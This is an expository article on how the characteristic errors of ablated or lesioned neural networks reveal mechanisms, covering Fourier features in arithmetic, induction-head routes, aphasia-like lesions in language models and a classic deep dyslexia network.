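One of the clearest error signatures in a pre-trained language model comes from Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers, to add two numbers, each up to 260. Every answer from 0 to 520 was a single token, so the model produced it in one step. It got 99.74% of 3,420 test questions right.

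For each question, the model scores every number from 0 to 520. Plotted in order, the scores form a curve, which Fourier analysis describes as a sum of regular waves. The shorter a wave's period, the higher its frequency. A wave with a period of 2 peaks at every second number, so it can separate even numbers from odd ones. A wave with a period of 10 peaks at numbers that share a last digit. A wave with a period of 520 has one broad peak, which indicates roughly how large the answer is.

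The answer to 15 + 93 is 108. This simplified illustration adds three short waves, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, to one long wave with a period of 520. All four have a height of 1 and peak at 108.

| Number | Three short waves | Long wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 0.12 | 0.9999 | 1.12 |
| 108 | 3.00 | 1.0000 | 4.00 |
| 113 | −1.00 | 0.998 | 0.00 |
| 118 | 3.00 | 0.993 | 3.99 |
| 208 | 3.00 | 0.355 | 3.35 |

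The total is highest at 108. Removing the long wave makes 108, 118 and 208 tie. Removing the short waves leaves 107 and 108 almost equal, so a little noise could change which one is chosen.

Zhou and his co-authors found that waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out in the outputs of both attention and MLP layers, while strong waves with longer periods appeared only in the MLPs. The predictions they read from the middle of the network, between layers 20 and 30, were mostly wrong but often within 10 of the right answer. They proposed that the MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer, while attention mainly works out exact properties such as its last digit.

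They tested this with a filter. The filter replaces the output of an attention or MLP layer with the nearest vector that adds none of the unwanted waves to the number scores. They set the boundary at the 50th component, which has a period of 10.4, and applied the filter to all layers at once.

| Waves removed | Removed from | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.9974 | 0.0073 |
| Low frequencies | Attention and MLPs | 0.0594 | 4.0842 |
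| Low frequencies | Attention | 0.9912 | 0.0352 |
| Low frequencies | MLPs | 0.3589 | 2.1399 |
| High frequencies | Attention and MLPs | 0.2708 | 1.8598 |
| High frequencies | Attention | 0.7836 | 0.5943 |
| High frequencies | MLPs | 0.9810 | 0.1213 |

The two ablations also produced different wrong answers. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 and still got the units digit right. Without high frequencies in attention, every error was smaller than 6. For 15 + 93, which is 108, typical wrong answers would be 118 or 158 after the first ablation and 107 or 110 after the second.

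### How much the filter guarantees

The two error patterns that Zhou and colleagues take as support for their account follow largely from how they defined the filter, which works in the space of output numbers. If the remaining waves repeat every ten numbers, removing the low frequencies removes, by definition, what separates 108 from 118 and 208, while removing the high frequencies removes what separates 108 from its neighbours. One could predict both patterns from the arithmetic of waves without knowing what attention or MLPs do.

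The boundary ensured that the remaining waves had periods shorter than 10.4, but it did not guarantee that the errors would be multiples of ten. If the model had relied on waves with periods of 2 and 9, the errors would have been multiples of 18. The misses of 10, 50 and 100 therefore confirm that the periods the researchers had seen in the scores are the ones that matter to the answers. The misses were also small, which shows that the rest of the model still got the size of the answer about right.

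The difference between attention and MLPs is more informative, because the filter treats both in the same way. Removing low frequencies lowered accuracy by 64 percentage points in the MLPs and by less than one in attention. Removing high frequencies lowered it by 21 points in attention and by less than two in the MLPs. Neither the definition of the filter nor the number of directions removed explains this reversal. If each frequency component counts as two directions, a sine and a cosine, the low-frequency filter removes 98 directions and the high-frequency filter removes 422, yet removing the 98 lowered accuracy far more in the MLPs. The table has no row for removing 98 random directions, which would have shown how much harm any filter of that size does.

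The division of labour is less clean than these four results suggest. If the harm added up, removing high frequencies from both attention and MLPs would lower accuracy by about 23 points, but it lowered it by 73. The MLPs' high frequencies evidently matter a good deal once those in attention are gone. Removing them from the MLPs alone barely shows this, since accuracy fell by less than two points. The loss gives a hint of it, because it rose about seventeenfold, so the model had become much less sure of answers that it still got right.

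A result obtained without the filter also supports the link between high frequencies and exact answers. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random starting weights, with no earlier training on text. This model showed none of the short waves. It got 94.44% of the test questions right, and its errors were all within 2 of the right answer. A model whose short waves had been filtered out made the same kind of error.

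### Errors of ten in intact models

Errors that are multiples of 10 are a signature of ablation in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL because the intact model makes hardly any errors. Its accuracy of 0.9974 means about nine wrong answers on the test set, compared with nearly 2,200 after removing low frequencies from the MLPs. In five other models, most errors are multiples of 10 even without ablation. Zhou and colleagues gave the intact open models GPT-J and Phi-2 four worked examples followed by a sum. Multiples of 10 made up 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's. The figure was 87% for Google's PaLM-2 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

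GPT-J's usual errors already tend to miss by a multiple of 10, so finding such errors after an ablation is much weaker evidence. If wrong answers were spread evenly from 0 to 520, only about 10% would miss by a multiple of 10, and each such error could favour a hypothesis that predicted it by a ratio of up to 10 to 1. If the rival hypothesis is that the ablation merely makes GPT-J make more of its usual errors, the ratio is at most 1.08 to 1. A researcher would have to look for something more specific, such as a change in the direction of the errors or in the sums on which they occur.

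GPT-J's usual errors also show that a histogram can mislead. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* tested the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Of its wrong answers, 45.7% were exactly ten too low and 27.9% were exactly ten too high. If dropped carries caused the answers that were ten too low, nearly all of these errors should fall on sums whose units digits add up to at least ten, which make up 45% of all sums. But such sums were not significantly more common among these errors than among the model's other errors, so the researchers rejected the explanation.

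They attribute the errors to the final step, in which the model turns its internal representation of the sum into scores. The leading period in those scores was most often 10, so numbers ten above and ten below the right answer also scored highly. The scores also tended to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers were more often too low than too high.

Levy and Geva (2024) offer a rival account in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They asked Llama 3 8B to solve 5,000 sums of seven numbers each, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers to add, about 80% of errors were in a single digit, often not the units digit. For a sum of 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. They argue that the model represents each digit separately, as a position on a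 circle of ten, and so can get one digit wrong and the others right. When they moved one digit halfway round its circle, the model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time and came close about half the time. The separate digits therefore seem to be part of the mechanism, but perhaps not all of it.

Sums with a 9 in the tens place could help distinguish the two accounts. Suppose the right answer is 195. A model with only a rough estimate of the sum might answer 205, which is ten too high and has two wrong digits. A model that gets only the tens digit wrong, giving 0 instead of 9, would answer 105, which is 90 too low. Both errors are multiples of ten, so the histogram has to show the exact size of each error.

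### What later studies changed

Later work has supported the finding of periodic features but revised the roles of attention and MLPs. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 in GPT-J and showed that removing the dimensions that carry them did about as much harm as removing the layer's whole output. However, GPT-J combined the two numbers mainly in its MLPs. Of the 20 most important attention heads, 11 mainly moved the numbers to the last position, five passed on a sum that MLPs had already computed, and only the remaining four might have helped to compute it.

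Nikankin and colleagues also found that MLPs mattered more than attention heads, and they regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism. MLPs are involved in the last digit too, since Baeumel and colleagues show an MLP neuron in Llama 3 8B that responds when the result ends in 6. None of these studies used the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, so the original result may well hold for that model, but attention does not seem to work out the last digit in language models generally.

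*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) questions a different step in the argument. The team, which includes everyone from the 2024 study, found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in the training text. To test whether a model had organised numbers by last digit, they trained a simple classifier on its number embeddings and scored it from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect. The classifier scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings but no better than chance on those of an LSTM, an older kind of network, even though the LSTM had a larger peak at period 10. Fu and colleagues prove that such a peak is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of classification, and name the 2024 paper among those that read too much into the peaks.

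Their criticism applies more to the observation that the waves exist than to the filter, which tested whether GPT-2-XL's answers depended on them. The criticism makes the ablation more important to the overall case. They also found that when a transformer learns addition from scratch with one token per number, its internal periods depend on the random starting point and the training method. The GPT-2-XL trained from scratch, which made small errors and had no short waves, might therefore have turned out differently in another run.

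### The unit whose loss cut words short

The same methods work when the output is a sequence. Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, trained an LSTM network to repeat words presented as a series of speech sounds. It learned 30,000 English words perfectly and correctly repeated 97.25% of invented words such as "quab". They then removed one unit from each of 128 copies of the network. Most of the copies got fewer than 20% of the test words wrong, but removing unit 49 raised the error rate to as much as 80%.

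The error rate was about equally high for real and invented words. Dager and his co-authors had hoped to find separate routes for the two, as in theories of human word repetition, but on that comparison the damage looked diffuse. Dividing the words by length instead revealed far more errors on long words. Psychologists often interpret this pattern in human patients as a sign of limited working memory.

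The outputs suggested that the network was stopping too early. After the loss of unit 49, it usually began to produce its end-of-word signal somewhere between the fourth and eighth sounds. It repeated "fishing" as "fish", and "framework" without its final K. Long words failed more often because more of them extended past the point where the network stopped. The early stopping also explained why the network no longer made fewer errors at the ends of words than in the middle, as it had when intact.

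To compare unit 49 with others, Dager and colleagues took every ablation that caused at least 50 errors and sorted the errors into four groups: words that ended early but were correct up to that point, words with the right sounds in the wrong order, words with substituted sounds, and everything else. Removing unit 49 mainly caused early endings. Removing unit 31, the only other unit whose removal did great harm, caused substitutions and changes of order, often with vowels swapped. The early endings were therefore not simply a result of severe damage to the network.

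These errors do not fully identify what unit 49 contributes. It might track a word's length, or it might help store the later sounds, and without those sounds the network would have nothing left to produce. In each of ten further networks trained from different random starting points, the single-unit removal that did the most harm also made words end too soon, so the effect was not an accident of one training run.

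## Reading the errors in generated text

A researcher can list every possible wrong digit before running an ablation, because there are only nine, but can't list every way a sentence can go wrong. Suppose a model should repeat "The cat slept on the warm roof". After three different ablations, it writes "The cat dozed on the hot roof", "The cat slept the cat slept the cat" and "Stock prices fell on Friday". An exact-match score counts all three as failures. To tell them apart, the researcher needs categories such as "same meaning in other words", "repetition" and "off topic", and must choose them before looking at the outputs.

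Somebody, or some other model, then has to sort the texts, and two scorers may disagree. The share of texts on which they agree is a poor guide when a category is rare. If each of two scorers marks 5 texts out of 100 as off topic, but never the same ones, they still agree on 90 of the 100. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so κ is about −0.05, slightly worse than guessing. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1.

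A badly damaged model produces incoherent text that can resemble almost any specific deficit. In Broca's aphasia, people speak in short, effortful phrases that often lack function words, but understand fairly well. In Wernicke's aphasia, they speak fluently but convey little, and understand poorly. A scorer who has to choose between these two labels will give one of them to a string of stray words, so the scoring scheme needs a separate category for text that is merely incoherent.

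### Two routes for copying

Copying tasks avoid part of the difficulty because the researcher knows the right output word for word. Feucht and colleagues used them to develop the dual-route model of induction, in which token induction heads, which copy single tokens, work in parallel with concept induction heads, which copy whole words by meaning.

To find the concept heads, they took a string of random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which the model reads as "w", "ax" and "wing". They then repeated the random string, so that "waxwing" should come next. In a second prompt, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, which left the model nothing to copy. They took one head's output at the last token of the repeated string in the first prompt, inserted it at the same position in the second, and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose. The next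 token there is "w", so a head that copies one token at a time should raise only the probability of "w". A head that already makes "ax" more likely is probably carrying the whole word.

The head's concept-copying score is the average rise in probability over 1,024 names and phrases. The token-copying score comes from the same procedure, but with random tokens in place of the word, and measures the rise in the next token's probability. A single head has little effect in this test. The highest concept-copying score in Llama-2-7b was 0.0011, about a tenth of a percentage point, which was roughly ten times the next highest.

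Two other observations support the distinction. Token heads mostly attended to the token they were about to copy, while concept heads attended to the end of the coming word, where models tend to store a word's meaning. Some heads also raised the probability of the token after next in random strings, but at most a third as much as the best heads did for real words, so the concept heads are not just copying short lists of tokens.

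For the ablations, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words and a matching second list with the last entry missing. The second list contained translations into English, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or the same words again. In the nonsense task, both lists contained the same random tokens. The models answered 1,024 prompts per task, and an answer counted as correct if its first token was right. The researchers left out pairs of different words that began with the same token, so that a model could not get a translation right by copying the original word. They mean-ablated the highest-scoring heads at every position, using averages over 1,024 random documents.

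| Task (Llama-2-7b) | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Spared |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Spared | Damaged |
| Copying English words | Spared | Spared |

The first two rows show the double dissociation. The third also fits the two-route model, since either route is enough to copy an English word. Removing both sets of heads together should then stop the copying, which neither ablation alone can test.

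The separation was less clear in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing the concept heads also damaged nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9b, removing the token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms as well as nonsense copying. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the two routes may be partly fused because Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion. In Llama-2-7b, the separation was also weaker for words that consist of a single token, where copying a token and copying a word are harder to tell apart.

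Accuracy on these tasks could not distinguish the concept heads from the function vector heads, which help a model work out what task the prompt calls for, because removing either group damages translation. Feucht and colleagues distinguished them by copying their outputs from one translation prompt into another. When they inserted the concept heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, the model wrote the Chinese for "child". When they inserted the function vector heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian prompt, the model translated the same word into English instead of Russian, although the language did not change in every pair of prompts. This suggests that ablating the concept heads would produce wrong words in the right language, while ablating the function vector heads would produce the right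 words in the wrong language. Sorting the ablated models' wrong translations into these two types would test that prediction.

### Paraphrase and the surviving route

Feucht and colleagues also showed models a sentence twice and had them write it again. The sentence began "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", and the intact Llama-2-7b repeated it exactly. Without its top 32 token heads, the model began "I have reread my comments on his lines" and ended with "borrowing from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light", which reverses the original order. It also changed "in many cases" to "many times".

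A paraphrase is informative because it preserves the meaning without the wording. If the model were still copying token by token, but less reliably, we would expect dropped or wrong tokens that mostly damaged the meaning. If it had lost all access to the sentence, it would have written about something else. The model replaced "in many cases" with "many times" in the right place, so it must have used something close to the phrase's meaning. The same reasoning applies to the patient who read CANARY as "parrot".

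Other outputs support the same conclusion. When asked to copy a four-line Python loop, Llama-3-8b wrote a single line that does the same thing. Llama-2-7b was asked to repeat a list of words but put them into sentences instead. For "visage", it wrote that a woman's face was covered in bandages, an error very like G.R.'s.

This evidence is qualitative, however, because Feucht and colleagues published only a handful of examples and did not count how often an ablated model paraphrases. They generated the text by random sampling, so another run might have produced different text. They also chose the number of heads to ablate for its effect, calling 32 a "sweet spot" at which models paraphrase but still copy to some extent.

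Some examples fit the account poorly. Llama-2-7b also condensed the Python loop into one line, but the line uses an undefined variable. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b repeated none of the words in the list and produced phrases about English and French instead. With 32 token heads removed, Pythia kept the opening of the sentence but then added a statement of agreement with the comments that is not in the original. With only 16 heads removed and more of the sentence supplied, Pythia copied nearly everything and moved one phrase.

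The examples also compare each ablated model only with its intact version. Removing 32 other heads might also make copying less exact. The model would then rely more on common English phrasing, and "comments on" is more common than "comments to". A stronger test would use several hundred sentences and several matched sets of heads. Raters who did not know which heads were removed would classify each output as an exact copy, a paraphrase, a change of meaning, unrelated text or broken text. If the dual-route model is right, paraphrases should be common only after token heads are removed.

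### The Text Aphasia Battery

When a model writes freely, there is no original to compare its text with, so Roll and colleagues used an existing checklist. The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB) adapts a short clinical test of aphasia for systems that only read and write. Its prompts test connected writing, word comprehension, sentence comprehension, and repetition. For each answer, a scorer marks 21 symptoms as present or absent. The scorer in this study was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the TAB's developers had checked against clinical experts on 561 texts by people and models.

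The symptoms have clinical names, but they describe only the text. When asked which object is used for cutting, one lesioned model answered a "kneec", which the TAB classifies as an error in the sound of a word. Another wrote "the" over and over, which counts as a stereotypy (a fixed, automatic phrase).

The five models, each with about a billion parameters, were Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, both with and without instruction training, and an instruction-trained Gemma 3. Every layer has seven weight matrices. In attention, the query and key matrices determine which tokens a head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on. In the MLP, the gate and up matrices set how active each neuron is, and the down matrix writes the result to the residual stream. The researchers zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of one matrix in one layer, gave the model 20 prompts, and always took the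 most probable next token. They scored 112,426 outputs from 2,528 such lesions.

Overall symptom rates were similar after attention and MLP lesions (56.8% and 59.4% of answers), so the mix of symptoms matters more. To compare it, the researchers treated each set of 21 symptom rates as a profile and measured the distance between profiles,

distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₂₁²),

where each d is the difference in one symptom's rate in percentage points. If only two symptoms differed, by 3 and 4 points, the distance would be 5. The actual distance between attention and MLP lesions was 3.73 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 5.66. When the lesion removed a whole matrix, it rose to 8.05.

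A distance of 3.73 is small, about as much as the profile changes between one level of severity and the next. More than half of the squared distance comes from a single symptom, unclear meaning, which was 2.72 points more common after MLP lesions. But the difference does follow the architecture. Of the 35 ways to divide the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, the division into MLP and attention gave the largest distance. The next largest was 3.27.

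The profile describes averages over many lesions, and a researcher who saw only one lesioned model's answers could barely tell which mechanism was damaged. Roll and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish attention lesions from MLP lesions by their profiles. On a model it had not seen, the classifier was right 55.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The intact models also showed many of the symptoms. On the prompts for connected text, each semantic symptom appeared on average in 4.4% of intact models' answers and 4.3% of lesioned models' answers. For the group that includes repetition, fixed phrases and wandering off topic, the averages were 32.3% and 33.4%. Only fluency symptoms clearly rose, from 0.0% to 1.3%. Small models that always choose the most probable token tend to repeat themselves, with or without a lesion. The figures of 56.8% and 59.4% are therefore poor measures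 of damage. The contrast between attention and MLP lesions is more reliable evidence, because both groups start from the same intact models.

### Checking the scorer

An apparent difference between lesions could come from how the model scored the outputs. Roll and colleagues had a second model, Gemma 4 E2B, rescore 300 outputs for ten symptoms. It agreed with Gemini, the original scorer, on 93.6% of judgements, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.455. Most symptoms are absent from most texts, so chance alone would have produced about 88% agreement.

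Both scorers also judged a balanced subset of lesions to the key matrix and the MLP. They found differences of similar size between the two kinds of lesion, 9.16 points for Gemini and 9.86 for Gemma, but in different symptoms. The cosine between the two sets of differences was −0.38, on a scale from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. A third scorer, from the Qwen family, was scarcely better than chance on 500 outputs, with a κ of 0.026.

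Any claim about a particular symptom is therefore weak, including that MLP lesions make text vaguer. Roll and colleagues accept this and treat the symptom names as descriptions under one fixed scorer. Gemini's own results also don't entirely fit the researchers' association of fluency problems with attention lesions. False starts, which the TAB counts under fluency, were about one point more common after MLP lesions.

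The more general claim, that attention and MLP lesions have different effects, does not depend on a scoring model. Roll and colleagues also computed ten simple features of the text, such as the share of characters that are letters, the share of distinct words and the overlap with the prompt, and these differed between the two kinds of lesion.

Single partial lesions are clearly noisy, because the errors depend partly on which weights the lesion happens to hit. In Gemma 3, the researchers redrew the random 75% of weights five times. In simple text features, two draws from the same matrix differed by 2.42 on average, nearly as much as a lesion to the key matrix differed from one to an MLP matrix (2.51). The contrast was larger on a smaller set scored for symptoms, where the difference between matrices was 1.27 times the difference between draws.

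Roll and colleagues also paired MLP lesions with attention lesions that disturbed the next-token predictions and the final internal state by nearly the same amount. The median distance between the paired profiles was 27.2 points. However, each profile averages about 20 answers, so a single answer can move a symptom's rate by five points. To judge whether the distance is strong evidence that the kind of lesion matters and not only the amount of damage, we would need to know how far apart the profiles of two equally damaging attention lesions are.

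### Depth and model size

The symptoms also depended on the lesion's location. Three grammatical symptoms, such as leaving out function words, peaked when the lesion was in the earliest layers, and several semantic ones peaked when it was in the first half of the model. Fluency problems and errors in the sound-form of words peaked with lesions about 60% of the way through. Lesions after about 70% had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues were surprised that problems with meaning came from earlier layers than problems with the form of words. They speculate that late layers deal more with the mechanics of producing the output because they are closer to it.

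This result is suggestive at best. The researchers scaled each symptom to its own maximum, which shows where it peaks but hides how rare it is. Each sound-form symptom appeared in only about 0.2% of outputs on average. An early lesion also corrupts the input to every later layer, so missing function words after one do not necessarily mean that early layers handle grammar.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, lesions to a single layer produced no detectable TAB symptoms, and accuracy did not fall in a separate check with 20 pairs of sentences. The lesioned layers may still contribute, since other layers may have compensated or the prompts may have been too easy to reveal the damage. When the researchers zeroed 25% of each gate matrix in several layers at once, 41% of answers contained repetition loops, compared with 2% for the key matrices. They interpret this as a return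 of the contrast found in small models, but it involves only one symptom, and a very unspecific one, since small models repeat themselves even when intact.

### Lesions that look like aphasia

Roll and colleagues compared the lesioned models' outputs with 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech, mostly by people with aphasia. The scorer found word-finding difficulty in 22.2% of the human texts and 0.3% of the models' outputs, and repetition loops in 10.9% of the human texts and 43.4% of the outputs. The symptoms also combined differently. In a subset labelled by clinicians, 50 of 306 human texts fitted the pattern of a classical syndrome, but none of 255 model texts did.

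Some lesions produced error profiles similar to those of patients with aphasia. The profile for lesions to the key matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with that of anomic aphasia, a mild form in which people struggle to find words. This was the only match that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But the same lesions had a similarity of 0.70 with healthy speakers, which is higher than the best match for Broca's aphasia, at 0.67. The match with anomic aphasia means little when healthy speakers match nearly as well.

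Other studies report much closer matches. Their lesions were targeted, and the way the researchers chose the targets matters a great deal.

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* describes experiments on two models, OLMoE and OLMo. The researchers trained copies of the models on 313 samples of speech from people with Broca's aphasia and 63 from people with Wernicke's. They ranked components by how strongly this training acted on their weights, then disabled the top 0.5% to 2%, so the selection did not depend on the text the lesioned models produced. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to 8 of the 64 small networks, or experts, in each layer. With 16 layers, 2% comes to about 20 experts. OLMo is an ordinary dense transformer.

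Their main measure was a text-only version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test that combines spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into a score out of 100. Targeted lesions lowered this score more than random lesions of the same number of components, and larger lesions lowered it further. This is fair evidence that the chosen components matter to the test, but the score can't identify a type of aphasia, because two patients with opposite deficits can have the same total. In the dense model, the Broca and Wernicke lesions ended up with similar scores. The clinical cut-off is also less meaningful than it sounds, because scores below 93.8 count as aphasia and the intact models scored only 93.97 to 94.82.

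The evidence that the lesions produce distinct aphasia types consists mainly of replies to one prompt, "How are you today?". After the Broca lesion, OLMoE answered only "Yes", and after the Wernicke lesion, the dense model answered "You are not an AI model." A classifier assigned 80% to 95% of outputs to the intended type, but those outputs came from the copies trained to imitate patients, not from the lesioned models. Also, the components that change most when a model learns to imitate Broca's aphasia may not be the ones whose loss would cause it.

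### Searching for a symptom

*Emergent modularity in large language models*, by Chengcheng Wang and colleagues (2025), labels a lesion by the patient group whose transcripts are most similar to the lesioned model's text. Some group is always the most similar, so the method assigns a label even when the text is noise. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* compares this method with its own and reports that human experts judged the resulting texts to be "model scrambles", meaning machine failures unlike any patient's speech.

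For that comparison, the researchers trained a classifier with five categories: healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, a combined class for two milder types, and scrambled model output. It correctly classified 83.3% of held-out transcripts. They then searched for sets of attention heads whose removal made the classifier assign a model's text to a target category, which was Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or aphasia of any type. The models' task was to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target, while the 2025 method succeeded in 2. The gap is partly due to the search optimising the same score that was used to compare the methods. But human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the lesioned models' answers, so the resemblance to aphasia was not purely an artefact of the classifier.

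One such lesion removed 101 of the 1,600 heads in Llama-2-13B-chat. The model still said it knew the story of Cinderella, but its whole retelling was "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The search had selected this lesion because its output was labeled as Broca's aphasia, so new prompts are needed to test whether it preserves comprehension while breaking production. Across the models, the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced their own type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. The successful lesions did cause general damage, with a median score of 4 on 15 short questions, compared with 8.5 for the intact models.

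Other results in the study are also evidence against specialised heads. The Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and task shared a median of 54% of the smaller lesion's heads, three times the overlap expected by chance. If removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, removing it nearly always made the answer more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. The induced types were also fragile, since removing a randomly chosen direction from the lesioned model's internal state ended the aphasia-like answer in at least 50 of 54 cases, mostly by turning it into scrambled text.

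The same researchers had more success with steering, which adds a direction to an intact model's internal state instead of removing heads. They computed each direction from the difference between the model's average state on patients' transcripts and on healthy speakers' transcripts. On new prompts, at least one of two experts labelled 44 of 76 answers steered towards Broca's aphasia as Broca-like, compared with 13 of 77 steered towards Wernicke's. The experts labelled 44 of the 77 answers steered towards Wernicke's as Wernicke-like, compared with 9 of the 76 steered towards Broca's. Models evidently represent something that distinguishes the two types. Steering shows that adding this information changes how a model writes, but not what any component normally contributes.

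### Matching patients one at a time

Naming pictures is easier to score than telling a story, because each picture has one expected name. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* tested LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, on the 175 pictures of the Philadelphia Naming Test, leaving out the 17 that the intact model named wrongly. A classifier sorted each answer into one of seven types: correct, related in meaning, similar in sound, both related in meaning and similar in sound, unrelated, a non-word, or no response. Its labels closely matched those of clinicians (κ = 0.87).

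They disturbed one layer at a time with random noise, in 4,000 settings that varied the layer, the share of units and the amount of noise, and ran each setting with 50 random seeds. For each of 278 patients, they looked for the run whose counts were closest to the patient's. A count matched if it differed from the patient's by no more than patients' counts vary when they take the test twice. For 97.8% of patients, some run matched at least six of the seven counts.

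This figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had 200,000 runs to choose from. If a run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a given patient by luck, a search of 4,000 independent runs would find a match 98% of the time. When the researchers took the median over seeds for each patient's best setting, the share of patients matched fell to 55.8%, and they had still chosen each setting to fit the patient.

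The study's fairest comparison gives real and artificial profiles the same number of attempts. Five randomly chosen settings included a match for 34.9% of patients, while five artificial profiles, with each count drawn separately from the model's results, included one for 25.8%. The way the model's errors occur together therefore helps it match patients, but only modestly. Part of the advantage may arise because real counts must add up to 175 and separately drawn counts need not. The advantage disappeared under a looser standard of five matching counts.

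The errors that the search failed to produce are more informative. Some patients often replace a word with a real word that sounds similar, and among those for whom this is the main error, it makes up about 38% of responses. In the damaged model, it never exceeded about 3.5% of responses when averaged over layers, and the model produced non-words instead. The researchers explain that the model does not index its vocabulary by sound, so damage cannot easily lead it to a similar-sounding word. This was the main error for four of the six patients whom no run matched on six counts.

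### What the two sides can claim

| Study | How the researchers chose the lesions | Did they select for the symptom? | Main control | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll and colleagues | Each matrix and layer in turn | No | Other matrices at the same layer and severity | Gemini, 21 symptoms |
| *Component-Level Lesioning* | Components most affected by training on patients' speech | Indirectly | Random components, same number | Clinical score, plus examples |
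| *Language Impairment as a Lens* | Search for heads until the classifier reports the target | Yes | Other search methods, new prompts | Five-way classifier and experts |
| *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models* | Best match for each patient | Yes | Artificial profiles with separately drawn counts | Seven-way classifier |

The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because Roll and colleagues measured what lesions usually do, while two of the other studies looked for a lesion that could produce a particular result. A model may have no tendency to fail like a patient, even if some of the vast number of possible lesions would make one of its answers sound like a patient's.

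Roll and colleagues' results support the claims that damage to attention and damage to MLPs have different average effects in small models, and that lesions of a single matrix do not reproduce the human mixture of symptoms. They did not test removing sets of heads across many layers, so some lesion of that kind might still produce a human-like result. Their comparison with patients also depends on a scorer whose judgements of individual symptoms do not match those of other models.

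The studies that report aphasia-like errors support the claims that damaged models produce more than noise and that people trained to recognise aphasia see something familiar in the results. The picture-naming study has the best scoring and the clearest categories of the four. But a lesion selected because it produced a symptom needs to produce it again on prompts not used to select it, and more often than equally damaging lesions do. Only *Language Impairment as a Lens* tested whether a selected type carried over to new prompts, and it almost never did.

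## How a characteristic error can point to the wrong function

An ablation can produce a regular, recognisable mistake that has little to do with what the missing component did. The hardest case for error signatures is a small network that imitates patients with deep dyslexia, such as G.R. These patients make errors of meaning, such as reading RIVER as "ocean", and nearly all of them also make visual errors, such as reading SCANDAL as "sandals". Most earlier theories explained the combination by injuries in several places. In *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, Hinton and Shallice (1991) produced both kinds of error with a single injury, which could be in virtually any part of their network.

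### A network that reads forty words

Plaut and Shallice (1993) describe the network in *Deep dyslexia*. It read 40 words of three or four letters, eight from each of five categories, such as animals and foods. Its 28 input units stood for letters in particular positions. Its 68 output units stood for features of meaning, such as "has legs" or "found on farms", and a typical word had about 15 of them. Another 40 intermediate units sat between the input and output units. A further 60 "clean-up" units received signals from the output units and sent signals back to them.

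The letters of a word first produced a rough pattern of features, which could be quite wrong, and over several steps this feedback moved the pattern towards the exact meaning of the nearest known word. A stable end state like this is called an attractor, and the starting patterns that lead to it are its basin of attraction. Attractors are useful for reading because words that look alike, such as CAT and COT, often have unrelated meanings, and it is hard for a network to turn nearly identical inputs into very different outputs. If the basins are wide, the letters only have to produce a pattern somewhere inside the right one.

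Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections, or added noise to the connection weights, and tested all 40 words after each lesion. They counted a word as the damaged network's answer if the pattern the network produced was close enough to that word's meaning (a cosine above 0.8) and clearly closer to it than to any other word's. If no word qualified, they counted the network as giving no answer.

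They called a wrong answer semantic if it came from the right word's category, visual if it shared a letter with the right word, and mixed if both were true. For CAT, "dog" is a semantic error, "cot" is visual, "rat" is mixed, and "mug" is unrelated. Plaut and Shallice later trained a copy of the network and cut connections in different places. The table covers lesions that left between 15% and 85% of answers correct. The error counts are calculated from the rates they report.

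| Connections damaged | Errors | Visual | Mixed | Semantic | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 211 | 30.3% | 36.5% | 24.6% | 8.5% |
| Intermediate to meaning units | 86 | 8.1% | 46.5% | 41.9% | 3.5% |
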